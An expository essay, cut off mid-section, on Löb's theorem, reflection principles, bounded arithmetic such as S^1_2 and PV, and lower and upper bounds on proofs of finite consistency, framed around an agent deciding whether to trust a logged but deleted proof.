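# How a reasoner with limited resources can trust its own axioms and proofs

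## Why a reasoner cannot prove its own proofs sound

In logic, self-trust is a reasoner's reliance on its own axioms and inferences. Two theorems limit it. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem (1955) is stronger. It shows that such a theory can prove "if this sentence has a proof in the theory, then it is true" only for sentences it already proves. Neither theorem covers the limits on time and memory that every actual reasoner has.

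Consider an agent that does all its mathematics in a theory T and keeps a log. The log records that the agent once found a proof of a sentence φ with at most n symbols, but the agent has since deleted the proof to save space. Suppose the log is accurate, so the agent knows that φ has a proof in T. May it use φ without proving it again?

The agent accepts whatever it proves, and it proved φ, but to justify using φ inside T it must get from "φ has a proof in T" to φ. The first sentence is about strings of symbols, while φ may be about prime numbers or the behaviour of a program. The agent could look for the proof again. There are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols, so the search would end eventually, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are already more than 10^50 strings of length 30. The agent would like a reason to use φ that takes less computation than finding the proof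 again.

### How a theory describes its own proofs

A theory here is a set of axioms and rules of inference, where an algorithm can recognise the axioms and the correct applications of the rules. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones, so an algorithm can check any purported proof. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, and include an induction scheme, by which every number has a property if zero has it and it passes from each number to the next. "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that φ has a proof from the axioms of T.

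PA is about numbers and has no words for proofs. Gödel's way round this was to code them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out, one assigns a number to each symbol, then to each formula (the code of φ is written ⌜φ⌝), then to each sequence of formulas. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a mechanically checkable relation between numbers, and an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) expresses it. T settles every single case: if the number p codes a proof of φ, then T proves Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝), and if it does not, T proves the negation. The provability predicate puts "there is" in front:

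□φ = ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)

If φ has a proof, T can use that proof to prove □φ, but if φ has none, T may be unable to prove ¬□φ, since no finite amount of checking covers every number that could encode a proof. The log entry in the example amounts to □_n φ, the statement that φ has a proof of at most n symbols, which immediately implies □φ.

Löb isolated three properties of □, now called the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives for PA in this form:

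- D1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

By D1, whenever the agent proves something, it can also prove that it has a proof. By D2, it knows that it can chain its proofs together. D3 is D1 carried out inside the theory. It means the agent can prove that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) derived D3 from a more general fact. The sentence □φ has the form "some x makes f(x) = 0" for a computable f, and T can prove that any true sentence of that form has a proof, which consists of the right x and the calculation showing that f(x) = 0.

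There are several ways to write down that T is trustworthy. The weakest is the consistency statement:

Con(T) = ¬□(0=1)

Local reflection is the claim the agent needs for its log. It consists of one axiom for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ

Uniform reflection covers all numerical instances of a formula φ(x) together:

∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x))

The dot means that the numeral for x is substituted into φ before asking about provability. Suppose the agent's log contained the general result that φ(k) has a proof for every number k. Uniform reflection would let the agent conclude ∀x φ(x), whereas local reflection yields only the instances, one at a time. Both forms are infinite lists of axioms because the single sentence "everything T proves is true" would need a definition of truth for T's language, which Alfred Tarski showed T cannot supply. Accordingly, Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and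 Implicit Commitment*, treats Con(T) as a minimal condition of soundness and local reflection as soundness stated one sentence at a time.

How much of this the agent needs depends on φ. Suppose φ has the form "every number x passes the test A", where a computation settles A for each x. Then Con(T) is enough. If φ were false, some number k would fail the test, and the computation showing this could be written out as a proof in T, so T would refute φ. Since T also proves φ, it would prove 0=1, contradicting Con(T). Consistency is not enough for sentences of other forms, because a consistent theory can prove false ones (an example appears below).

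### Löb's theorem, step by step

Halbach's short proof that T cannot prove every instance of its own local reflection schema uses only D1. Take a sentence γ for which T proves γ ↔ ¬□γ. T then proves □γ → ¬γ, so if it also proves □γ → γ, it proves ¬□γ. From ¬□γ and the equivalence, T proves γ, and by D1 it proves □γ. T therefore proves both □γ and ¬□γ, so it is inconsistent.

So no consistent reasoner can give itself a blanket guarantee. The agent with the log might not mind. It never asked for a guarantee covering peculiar sentences like γ, only for □φ → φ where φ is the ordinary sentence in its log. Löb's theorem rules out this more modest request too:

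If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof needs one tool, the diagonal lemma: for any formula C(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ C(⌜D⌝). The lemma guarantees only this provable equivalence, which is all the argument uses, though people often describe D as asserting that it has the property C. Applying the lemma to "if x is provable, then φ" gives the sentence λ.

1. T ⊢ λ ↔ (□λ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
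2. T ⊢ □(λ → (□λ → φ)), from step 1 by D1.
3. T ⊢ □λ → □(□λ → φ), from step 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from step 3 by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ □λ → □□λ, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □λ → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □λ → φ, from step 6 and the assumption T ⊢ □φ → φ.
8. T ⊢ λ, from step 7, because step 1 makes λ equivalent to exactly that conditional.
9. T ⊢ □λ, from step 8 by D1.
10. T ⊢ φ, from steps 7 and 9.

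Everything down to step 6 holds for any φ whatever. The assumption of trust enters once, at step 7, and the rest is immediate.

Löb's paper gives a version of the proof in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and hence A is true. A can be any sentence, so this is a paradox. When provability replaces truth, step 6 gives only □φ, not φ. A theory that proves □φ → φ can then derive φ. Leon Henkin prompted the paper by asking whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It is, because T proves □φ → φ for such a φ by construction.

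Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0=1. T refutes 0=1, so inside T, □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent to ¬□(0=1), which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0=1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, remark that Löb's theorem is in effect the second incompleteness theorem for T + ¬φ. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves that φ has no proof in T, which is the same as proving that T + ¬φ is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T + ¬φ is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

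If the log entry is accurate, T proves φ, so T also trivially proves □φ → φ. But by Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it proves φ. The agent therefore cannot prove in advance that its future log entries will be reliable for sentences it has not yet settled. Before treating the conditional as an easier substitute for the missing proof of φ, the agent must also ask how long a proof of the conditional would be.

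A reasoner cannot escape this restriction just by limiting its mathematics to feasible computation. According to *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018), a standard provability predicate satisfies all three derivability conditions even in S^1_2, a theory that Samuel Buss built around computations that finish in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that the logic of Löb's theorem is sound for IΔ0+Ω1, a theory too weak to prove that every number x has a power 2^x. Gödel's theorems do not apply to all arithmetic, however. The theory of addition alone, without multiplication, is complete and falls outside them.

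Another escape is to choose a different formula for provability. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser proposed counting φ as provable when some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, Rosser's formula holds of exactly the sentences that T proves, and T can prove the consistency statement written with it. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because Rosser's formula does not satisfy all the derivability conditions. The formula probably gives a reasoner nothing useful, since the reasoner must already know that T is consistent to know that "provable in Rosser's sense" coincides with "provable". Rosser's formula also satisfies D1 when T is consistent, so by Halbach's short argument T cannot prove all the conditionals "if φ is provable in Rosser's sense, then φ". The agent would therefore have a consistency statement of sorts but still no general justification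 for relying on the proofs in its log.

### Adding the missing axiom

T's consistency may still be provable, but only by using something T lacks. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, reviews the standard examples for PA. Ordinary set theory proves PA consistent by showing that all its axioms are true of the natural numbers. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen proved it in a system neither weaker nor stronger than PA, which adds a principle about descending sequences of certain infinite ordinals to very elementary arithmetic. Neither proof convinced everyone. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected PA was inconsistent. Chow argues that any consistency proof assumes something, and that a doubter can always ask for a proof of that assumption. He adds that a system's proof of its own consistency would hardly settle a doubt about it, because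 an inconsistent system would also prove itself consistent.

The usual response is therefore to adopt the missing statement as an axiom. A reasoner that accepts T and believes T is consistent moves to T + Con(T). If it believes T's theorems are true, it moves instead to T plus local or uniform reflection for T. In T plus local reflection, □φ → φ is an axiom, so the agent can infer φ from the old entry in the log.

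But call the enlarged theory T′, and suppose the agent later proves ψ using the new axiom, logs that it did so, and deletes the proof. The log entry records a proof in T′, so to use ψ the agent needs □′ψ → ψ, where □′ means provability in T′. Its axioms cover only □. An algorithm can still recognise the axioms of T′, and T′ contains at least as much arithmetic as T, so the derivability conditions hold for □′ and the ten steps above still work with □′ in place of □. T′ can therefore prove that T's proofs are sound, but not that its own are.

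One can repeat the move and get a sequence:

T₀ = T, T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

Each theory in the sequence proves the consistency of those before it. We can extend the sequence past all the finite stages by pooling their axioms into one theory T_ω and then adding Con(T_ω). Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939, indexing the stages by ordinals, which continue the counting past the finite numbers. He found that, with local reflection added at each stage, for any true sentence of the form "every number passes the test A", some sequence of length ω + 1, just past the finite stages, ends in a theory that proves it. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that with uniform reflection the same holds for every true sentence of arithmetic, though it takes longer sequences.

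Even so, patience alone cannot lead a reasoner from PA to all arithmetical truth, because of how the infinite stages are described. At each stage the theory needs a definition of its own axioms, and what it proves depends on the definition chosen. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that Turing and Feferman both used non-standard definitions, which one can recognise as defining the natural theory only if one already knows the target sentence to be true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) quotes Turing's verdict on his own result: "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." No single sequence works for all true sentences either, since it would end in a theory with recognisable axioms that proved every truth of the simple form above, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

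Routinely adding Con(T) to a theory T carries a further risk. Assume PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, and let T be PA together with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, because if it led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency. But its added axiom is false, and T proves its own inconsistency, since every proof in PA is also a proof in T. Adding Con(T) therefore produces a contradiction. Halbach uses this example against careless formulations of the idea that accepting a theory commits one to its soundness. Adding Con(T) is safe for an agent whose axioms are all true, because Con(T) is then true too, but it can produce a contradiction if the axioms are merely consistent, and the agent has no general test for whether its axioms are true.

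### Three things that go by the name of self-trust

A reasoner can act on its theorems without believing that its proofs are sound, or even having the concept of provability. An agent that has proved a bridge design will hold can build the bridge, and building it does not require asserting any further sentence. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern which sentences T proves, so they do not prevent the agent from acting on its proofs.

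A reasoner may also vouch for each proof it can exhibit. For every particular number p, T proves

Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝) → φ

and the reason is almost too simple. Either p codes a proof of φ, in which case T proves φ and so the conditional, or it does not, in which case T can check that and prove the conditional from the falsity of its first half. This schema is called small reflection. It would have served the agent perfectly well on the day it wrote the log entry, when it still had p.

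The third claim is the general one that whatever has a proof is true. The agent needs it because it knows from the log that some p exists but no longer knows which. Small reflection for each p separately does not establish □φ → φ, just as checking numbers one by one does not establish Con(T). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this gap with the formula "x does not code a proof of 0=1". If PA is consistent, it proves every numerical instance of this formula but not the generalization over all numbers.

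So the theorems only prevent a reasoner from asserting that its proofs are sound in general. People sometimes read more than this into Gödel, but an agent may not need the general claim for many purposes. It does seem to need it when it has lost a proof but still wants to rely on the conclusion, and when it must approve a successor whose proofs it has not yet seen. The difficulty with successors is known as the Löbian obstacle.

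### What limited resources change

The log recorded that the proof had at most n symbols, which the unbounded □ omits. With the bound restored, T proves □_n φ → φ for any fixed n. If φ has a proof that short, T proves φ. If it has none, T can check every string of at most n symbols and prove that none is a proof of φ. For any fixed n, T also proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0=1.

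The proof by exhaustion is useless to the agent because it is longer than the search the agent was trying to avoid. But it shows that a proof of trust exists, so the remaining question is how long it has to be. A proof much shorter than the list of all strings, such as one whose length grows as a small power of n, could be well worth having.

The other question is whether a bound on proof length removes Löb's block or only postpones it. The answer depends on step 5 of the derivation, which went from □λ to □□λ without regard for length. A proof that some proof of n symbols exists will generally have more than n symbols, since it has to describe the original and check it line by line. With bounded boxes, the two sides of step 5 therefore have different length bounds, and the argument goes through only if those bounds allow for the extra length.

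## Feasible arithmetic: theories matched to polynomial-time reasoning

PA is a poor model of a reasoner with limited resources because it proves that objects exist which no computer could write down. For example, it proves that 2^x exists for every number x, but if x has 100 digits, 2^x has more than 10^98 digits. An agent reasoning in PA can therefore prove that a proof or plan exists without having a practical way to produce it.

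Logicians have built weaker theories in which this cannot happen. They usually take practical computation to mean polynomial-time computation, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Rohit Parikh began this work in 1971 by restricting induction. Buss developed the idea into a graded series of theories in the 1980s. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes this change as one from repair to stratification.

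Buss's theory S^1_2 is matched to polynomial time. If S^1_2 proves that for every x there is a y with φ(x, y), where φ is a Σ^b_1 formula (a class defined below), then some polynomial-time algorithm computes such a y from x. Conversely, every polynomial-time function has a Σ^b_1 definition for which S^1_2 proves that each input has a value. So the provably total functions of S^1_2, in Buss's sense, which requires a Σ^b_1 definition, are exactly the polynomial-time functions.

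This requirement is strict. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the AKS algorithm, which decides in polynomial time whether a number is prime. If S^1_2 proved the algorithm correct, it would prove that every number above 1 that the algorithm rejects has a proper divisor, and by Buss's theorem that proof would yield a fast method of finding the divisor. Nobody knows a fast method of factoring, and much of cryptography assumes that there is none. So a reasoner confined to S^1_2 presumably cannot prove that AKS works, even though it can run the algorithm.

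The match with polynomial time limits what S^1_2 can prove to exist, but not how long its proofs can be. Some of its theorems have no proof short enough to fit on any computer. S^1_2 therefore models a reasoner who has a feasible method for finding whatever it proves to exist, which is not quite the same as a reasoner with a fixed budget of time and memory.

### Bounded quantifiers and short inductions

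Besides 0, 1, addition and multiplication, the language of S^1_2 has the length function |x|, which counts the binary digits of x, and a function called smash:

x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|)

If x and y have 1,000 binary digits each, x # y has about a million. A bounded quantifier has the form "for all x ≤ t" or "there is an x ≤ t". It is sharply bounded if the bound is a length, |t|. If t has 1,000 binary digits, "there is an x ≤ |t|" leaves about a thousand candidates, which a computer can try one by one, while "there is an x ≤ t" can leave as many as 2^1000.

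A Σ^b_1 formula consists of bounded "there is" quantifiers followed by a polynomial-time test. Such formulas define exactly the problems in NP, those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Π^b_1 formulas have "for all" in place of "there is".

PA has induction for every formula. S^1_2 has it only for formulas of these two kinds, and only in a weakened form, which Beckmann and Yamagata (2022), in *On Proving Consistency of Equational Theories in Bounded Arithmetic*, state as follows:

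A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(x+1)) → ∀x A(|x|)

Length induction has the same premises as ordinary induction, but it concludes that A holds only for lengths, where the length of a number is how many binary digits it has. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, going from A(0) to A(1) and onwards can take nearly 2^1000 steps under ordinary induction, but takes only 1,000 under length induction. Allowing formulas with more alternations of bounded quantifiers gives the theories S^2_2, S^3_2 and so on, each at least as strong as the one before. Their union is S_2. Whether these theories differ is an open problem.

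Parikh's theorem shows why none of these theories can prove that exponentiation is always defined. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) states that if S^1_2 proves that for every x there is a y with φ(x, y), where φ has only bounded quantifiers, then it also proves that some such y is below t(x), for a fixed term t of the language. Terms built from addition, multiplication and smash have values whose length is at most a fixed power of |x|. But 2^x has x + 1 binary digits, which is exponential in |x|, so no term bounds 2^x for every x, and S^1_2 does not prove that 2^x always exists. For the same reason, as *Feasibly Constructive Proof of Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2024) notes, a theory of this kind cannot prove that for every n there is a number with n binary digits.

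In 1975, Stephen Cook had proposed a different theory for polynomial-time reasoning, called PV. Each line of a PV proof is an equation between terms, with no quantifiers and no "and" or "or". PV has a function symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm and an axiom for each clause of the algorithm's definition. Its induction rule lets one conclude that two functions are equal if they start with the same value and obey the same recursion. *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic* (2025) explains how close PV is to S^1_2, even though PV looks much weaker. A first-order version of PV, called PV_1, proves no equations beyond those of PV. If S^1_2 proves that for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given feasible test, then PV_1 proves it too. A theory is consistent if every x passes the feasible test of not being a proof of 0=1, so S^1_2 and PV prove the same consistency statements.

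### How large the codes get

A reasoner without exponentiation might be unable to talk about its own proofs, since Gödel's codes for them are often huge. Whether it can depends on how fast the codes grow. In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) go through the estimates of this growth to explain why they chose S^1_2 as the base theory for an argument about what a reasoner is committed to.

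The strings over a two-letter alphabet, a and b, can be listed by length, and alphabetically within each length: the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa and so on. The code of a string is its place in the list, counting from 0, so ab has code 4. There are 2^n strings of length n and 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so a string of length n has a code of about 2^n, and a string with code s has a length of about |s|.

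Joining two strings adds their lengths. The code of the result is therefore about 2^(|s₁|+|s₂|), which is about s₁ × s₂, and a theory with multiplication can handle that. Substitution is more expensive. In the worst case the string s consists of nothing but the variable x, and one replaces every x by the string t. The result has length |s|·|t| and a code of about

2^(|s|·|t|) ≈ s^|t|

No fixed polynomial in s and t bounds this number. The reasoning behind Parikh's theorem therefore shows that a theory with only addition and multiplication cannot prove that substitution always has a result, and without substitution it can hardly describe a logical rule. But the number is almost exactly s # t. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic I* gives this as one reason for including the smash function, #, in the language.

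Logic books usually write the number n as 0 preceded by n successor symbols. That string has n + 1 symbols and hence a code of about 2^n, so S^1_2 cannot prove that every number has a numeral. Łełyk and Nicolai use binary-style numerals, which build the numerals for 2n+1 and 2n+2 from the numeral for n by doubling. A million then takes 19 rounds of doubling rather than a million successor symbols. Uniform reflection substitutes the numeral for x into φ, so it makes sense in a feasible theory only with binary-style numerals.

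With these choices made, proof checking is feasible. A candidate proof with m symbols has at most m lines. The checker compares each line with the axioms, then looks for earlier lines from which a rule yields it. If the rules use two premises, there are at most m² pairs to try for each line. The total work is bounded by a fixed power of m, so Prf(x, y) is a polynomial-time test. S^1_2 can prove the basic facts about this test, for example that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. Neither the checking nor the proofs of these facts require numbers as large as 2^x.

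The log entry from the running example, "φ has a proof of at most n symbols", also fits in this setting, provided that n is the length of some number the agent already has. It is then a Σ^b_1 statement. But the log may record n in binary, where forty digits are enough to write a trillion, and S^1_2 does not prove that for every number n there is a string of length n. A meaningful notion of feasibility for the log therefore has to measure the resources needed to use an entry against n, the length of the lost proof, rather than against the number of digits in n.

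### What S^1_2 can prove consistent

S^1_2 is much weaker than PA, but the derivability conditions still hold for it. So by Gödel's second theorem, if S^1_2 is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Logicians then tried to prove weaker consistency statements. Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed that even S_2, the union of Buss's theories, does not prove the consistency of Robinson arithmetic, a theory with simple axioms for successor, addition and multiplication but no induction. Yamagata (2018), in *Consistency Proof of a Fragment of PV with Substitution in Bounded Arithmetic*, attributes this less to the arithmetic than to the free use of unbounded quantifiers in the proofs. That suggests considering only bounded proofs, in which every formula is bounded, but Pudlák (1990), in *A note on bounded arithmetic*, showed that S_2 does not prove that even the bounded proofs of S^1_2 are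 free of contradiction. Gaisi Takeuti, and later Buss and Ignjatović, showed that this remains true when S^1_2 is also stripped of induction.

Surprisingly, a theory without induction is nearly as hard to prove consistent as the same theory with it. Buss and Ignjatović (1995) found a reason in *Unprovability of Consistency Statements in Fragments of Bounded Arithmetic*. If one of Buss's theories proves that every x has a property φ of suitably low complexity, then S^1_2 proves that each instance of φ has a proof without induction that uses only formulas of low complexity. Induction helps prove the general statement, but ordinary steps can replace it for any one number.

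The same paper states that PV does not prove the consistency of PV⁻, which is PV without its induction rule. Besides equations, the version of PV⁻ in the proof has inequalities, propositional connectives, and a list of extra axioms about the basic functions. Buss and Ignjatović thought the result would carry over to the purely equational system, because arithmetic can imitate logic. If one replaces "t = u" with a function Eq(t, u) that equals 0 when the two are equal and 1 otherwise, and "or" with multiplication, a provable statement should become a provable equation with 0. Yamagata found a gap in this argument. The law x = x becomes Eq(x, x) = 0, and deriving that equation from the definition of Eq takes induction, which PV⁻ lacks. Their argument therefore establishes the unprovability result for the system with propositional logic and the extra axioms, but not for the purely equational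 one.

For purely equational systems, the answer is positive. Arnold Beckmann showed in 2002 that S^1_2 proves the consistency of the version of PV that lacks induction and the substitution rule, which derives any instance of an equation from the equation itself. Yamagata restored the substitution rule and proved consistency in the stronger theory S^2_2. Beckmann and Yamagata then proved consistency with substitution in S^1_2, for a wider class of systems whose functions may have any recursive definition of a certain simple form and need not be computable in polynomial time.

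S^1_2 cannot prove such a system consistent in the obvious way, by evaluating both sides of each equation and showing that they agree, because short terms can have enormous values. If d(x) writes the string x twice, then d applied 300 times to a single digit is a term of about 300 symbols whose value has 2^300 digits. Beckmann found that this kind of growth invalidated an earlier draft of Yamagata's proof. In his counterexample, one function makes a very long string and another discards it, so the equation has a proof of constant length even though full evaluation takes longer as the string grows.

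Beckmann and Yamagata solve this by allowing incomplete values. A star stands for an unknown part of a string, so *01 stands for any string ending in 01. They start with an empty table of approximate function values and add finitely many entries as they go through a derivation. They show that if the derivation ends in t = u, then for any approximate value of one side, the other side gets a value at least as informative after a number of additions bounded by the derivation's length. The value of 0 is complete and does not approximate 1, so no derivation ends in 0 = 1.

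Yamagata's induction needed S^2_2 because its hypothesis, that for every computation of one side there is a computation of the other, had two alternating quantifiers. Beckmann and Yamagata extract from the derivation an explicit list of instructions for producing the second computation. These instructions replace the existential quantifier, so the hypothesis becomes a Π^b_1 statement and the short induction of S^1_2 is enough.

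This is a modest gain for a reasoner interested in its own soundness. The theory proves that unfolding definitions and substituting terms never leads to 0=1, but PV⁻ contains hardly any of the reasoning that makes S^1_2 useful. These results also do not separate Buss's theories from one another. A proof in S_2 that the richer PV⁻ with propositional logic is consistent would separate S^1_2 from S_2, since S^1_2 does not prove this, but Yamagata says that his method does not extend to the richer system. Such a separation would still leave open whether P equals NP, because a proof that the theories differ does not show that the corresponding complexity classes do.

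### Propositional proofs that S^1_2 can prove sound

*Induction rules in bounded arithmetic* (2018) says that theories like S^1_2 are too weak to prove the consistency of interesting first-order theories, but that they do prove soundness for propositional logic. A propositional formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it is a tautology if every assignment of truth values makes it true. Pudlák uses the standard definition of a propositional proof system, which is any polynomial-time function whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. The input is the proof and the output is the formula proved.

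The system matched to S^1_2 is Extended Frege. It has the axioms and rules of an ordinary logic textbook, and it also lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a long formula. For any proof system P, the reflection principle is a single sentence:

∀x ∀y (Prf_P(x, y) → Taut(y))

Tarski's theorem rules out a single sentence of this kind for T's own theorems, but not here, because a computer can check in polynomial time whether a formula is true under a given assignment. Taut(y) means that the formula y is true under every assignment.

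S^1_2 proves this sentence for Extended Frege as follows. Given any proof and any assignment to the variables of its last line, we compute a truth value for each abbreviation in the order the proof introduces them. The first line is true under this assignment, and if all lines up to the k-th are true, so is the next, because the rules preserve truth. The number of lines is at most the length of the proof, so the short induction of S^1_2 is enough. The same argument fails for S^1_2's own proofs, because their lines contain quantifiers and no feasible computation decides whether such a line is true.

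Suppose the agent's log records that a propositional formula φ had an Extended Frege proof of at most n symbols, but the proof itself is lost. If the agent reasons in S^1_2, it can conclude that φ is a tautology and use it under any assignment, without recovering the proof or having established φ another way. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because the entry is about provability in Extended Frege, not in S^1_2. The same soundness proof works for every such entry, so this takes less work than searching for the lost proof again.

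For a feasible test A, one can write a propositional formula that is a tautology exactly when every number of at most k binary digits passes A. If S^1_2 proves that all numbers pass, a polynomial-time algorithm can construct Extended Frege proofs of these formulas, with length at most a fixed power of k. *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) therefore treats a proof in S^1_2 as a very succinct description of a family of propositional proofs.

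This translation also shows that Extended Frege is the strongest propositional system that S^1_2 proves sound, up to a polynomial increase in proof length. Suppose S^1_2 proves another propositional system P sound. The translation turns that soundness proof into short Extended Frege proofs of "if x is a P-proof of y, then y is true". Given a P-proof of φ, one substitutes it for x and φ for y, checks it by calculation inside Extended Frege, and obtains an Extended Frege proof of φ that is only polynomially longer. P can also be Extended Frege itself, which therefore has short proofs of its own soundness, one for each bound on the length of the proofs in question. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, since the proof for a given bound may itself be longer than the bound.

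S^1_2 can check proofs in stronger systems, but it may be unable to prove that those systems are sound. Fleming and colleagues consider a task that starts with a list of conditions, an assignment, and a purported proof that no assignment meets all the conditions. The task is to find either a condition that the assignment violates or a mistake in the proof. A computer can do this quickly by checking the conditions and the proof, but the claim that it always succeeds amounts to the claim that the proof system is sound. For a system called G_1, which adds some quantifiers over truth values to Extended Frege, they show that S^1_2 cannot prove any algorithm for this task correct unless a seemingly stronger theory, with full induction for Σ^b_1 formulas, proves no more statements of a simple universal form than S^1_2 does.

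The agent's log becomes a problem again when it records proofs in S^1_2 itself. One can count a proof in S^1_2 that φ is a tautology as a propositional proof of φ. Pudlák reports a result of Jan Krajíček that the resulting proof system is equivalent to the strongest one that S^1_2 + Con(S^1_2) proves sound. To rely on such entries in general, the agent would therefore have to add Con(S^1_2), as in the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ above. It would not need to if S^1_2 could prove that Extended Frege matches every such proof with one only polynomially longer. Nobody knows whether Extended Frege can match them, and Pudlák connects that question to a conjecture about the proof complexity of finite consistency statements, that is, statements that a theory has no proof of 0=1 up to a given length.

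## Consistency for proofs of limited length

An agent that still has a proof needs very little extra work to justify using its conclusion. If the log entry for φ includes the proof itself, with code p, the agent can use small reflection:

Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝) → φ

T proves this conditional for every particular p, and the proofs are short. If p codes a proof of φ, T's proof of the conditional is only slightly longer than the proof p codes. Otherwise, it includes a written-out check that p does not code a proof of φ.

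Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, assumes that if p codes a proof of φ in T, then S^1_2 has a proof of this fact whose length is polynomial in the lengths of p and φ. The same holds when p does not code a proof of φ, since a computer can decide which is the case in polynomial time. So a reasoner that has a proof in front of it can prove that the proof is valid with only polynomially more work than reading it.

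S^1_2, the theory matched to polynomial time, also proves that every instance of small reflection is provable. Łełyk and Nicolai rely on this fact, which for a single sentence φ reads:

S^1_2 ⊢ ∀y □(Prf(ẏ, ⌜φ⌝) → φ)

The placement of "for all y" outside the box matters because moving it inside would turn the statement into □(□φ → φ), which by Löb's theorem is true only if φ has a proof. A reasoner can therefore know in advance that it will be able to vouch for any proof it is shown, without being able to vouch for the proofs it never sees.

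### A lower bound

The agent with the lost proof has no p, only the bound n. The least it could want to know about all proofs of that size is that none of them ends in a contradiction:

Con_T(n) = ¬□_n(0=1)

If a theory T is consistent, then for each n, T can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, by checking every string of up to that length. For PA, *Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent* (2017) gives the time for this check as c^n for some constant c. Pudlák's *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements* (1986) begins by asking whether T has a feasible proof of the same statement, which Gödel's theorem leaves open.

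With binary-style numerals, the length of the sentence Con_T(n) grows only as log n. The theory T + Con(T) proves it in on the order of log n symbols, by substituting n into the general statement. T lacks that axiom, and its proofs must be much longer. The logician Harvey Friedman showed in an unpublished 1979 manuscript that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols.

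The argument follows Gödel's but keeps track of proof lengths. Suppose that whenever a sentence has a proof of at most m symbols, T can prove that such a proof exists, and can do so in at most h(m) symbols. Take a sentence δ for which T proves δ ↔ ¬□_m δ.

1. Suppose δ has a proof of at most m symbols. Then T proves □_m δ in at most h(m) symbols.
2. From the same proof of δ and the equivalence, T proves ¬□_m δ in slightly more than m symbols.
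3. Together these give a proof of 0=1 with about h(m) + m symbols. Since T is consistent, δ has no proof of at most m symbols.
4. T can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, in a proof whose length depends only on the number of digits in m. So T has a short proof of Con_T(n) → δ, where n is about h(m) + m.
5. If Con_T(n) had a proof much shorter than m, adding the short proof from step 4 would give a proof of δ with at most m symbols, which step 3 rules out.

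So the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has at least about m symbols. If h(m) grows as m², then n does too, and the bound is about the square root of n. The exponent comes from the increase in proof length under D3, the derivability condition that takes a reasoner from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable".

In the mailing-list post *Goedel's Second*, Friedman (2017) recalls that his original argument used this step twice and assumed that h squares the length, so it gave a lower bound of only n^(1/4). Using the step once gives n^(1/2). He now thinks h(m) is much closer to m, probably m times some logarithmic factor, which would bring the lower bound close to n.

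Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If T proved Con(T), it would prove each Con_T(n) by substitution, in a number of symbols that grows only as log n. For large n, this is less than the n^ε symbols that the lower bound requires.

### Proving finite consistency without a search

Friedman asked whether T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). Pudlák proved in 1986 that it does for a wide class of theories, although analogy with Gödel's theorem would suggest the opposite.

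His proof shows that every line of a short proof is true. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed depth, where depth measures how deeply connectives and quantifiers are nested. A proof of at most n symbols contains no formula of depth greater than n, so a partial truth definition Tr_n covers every line.

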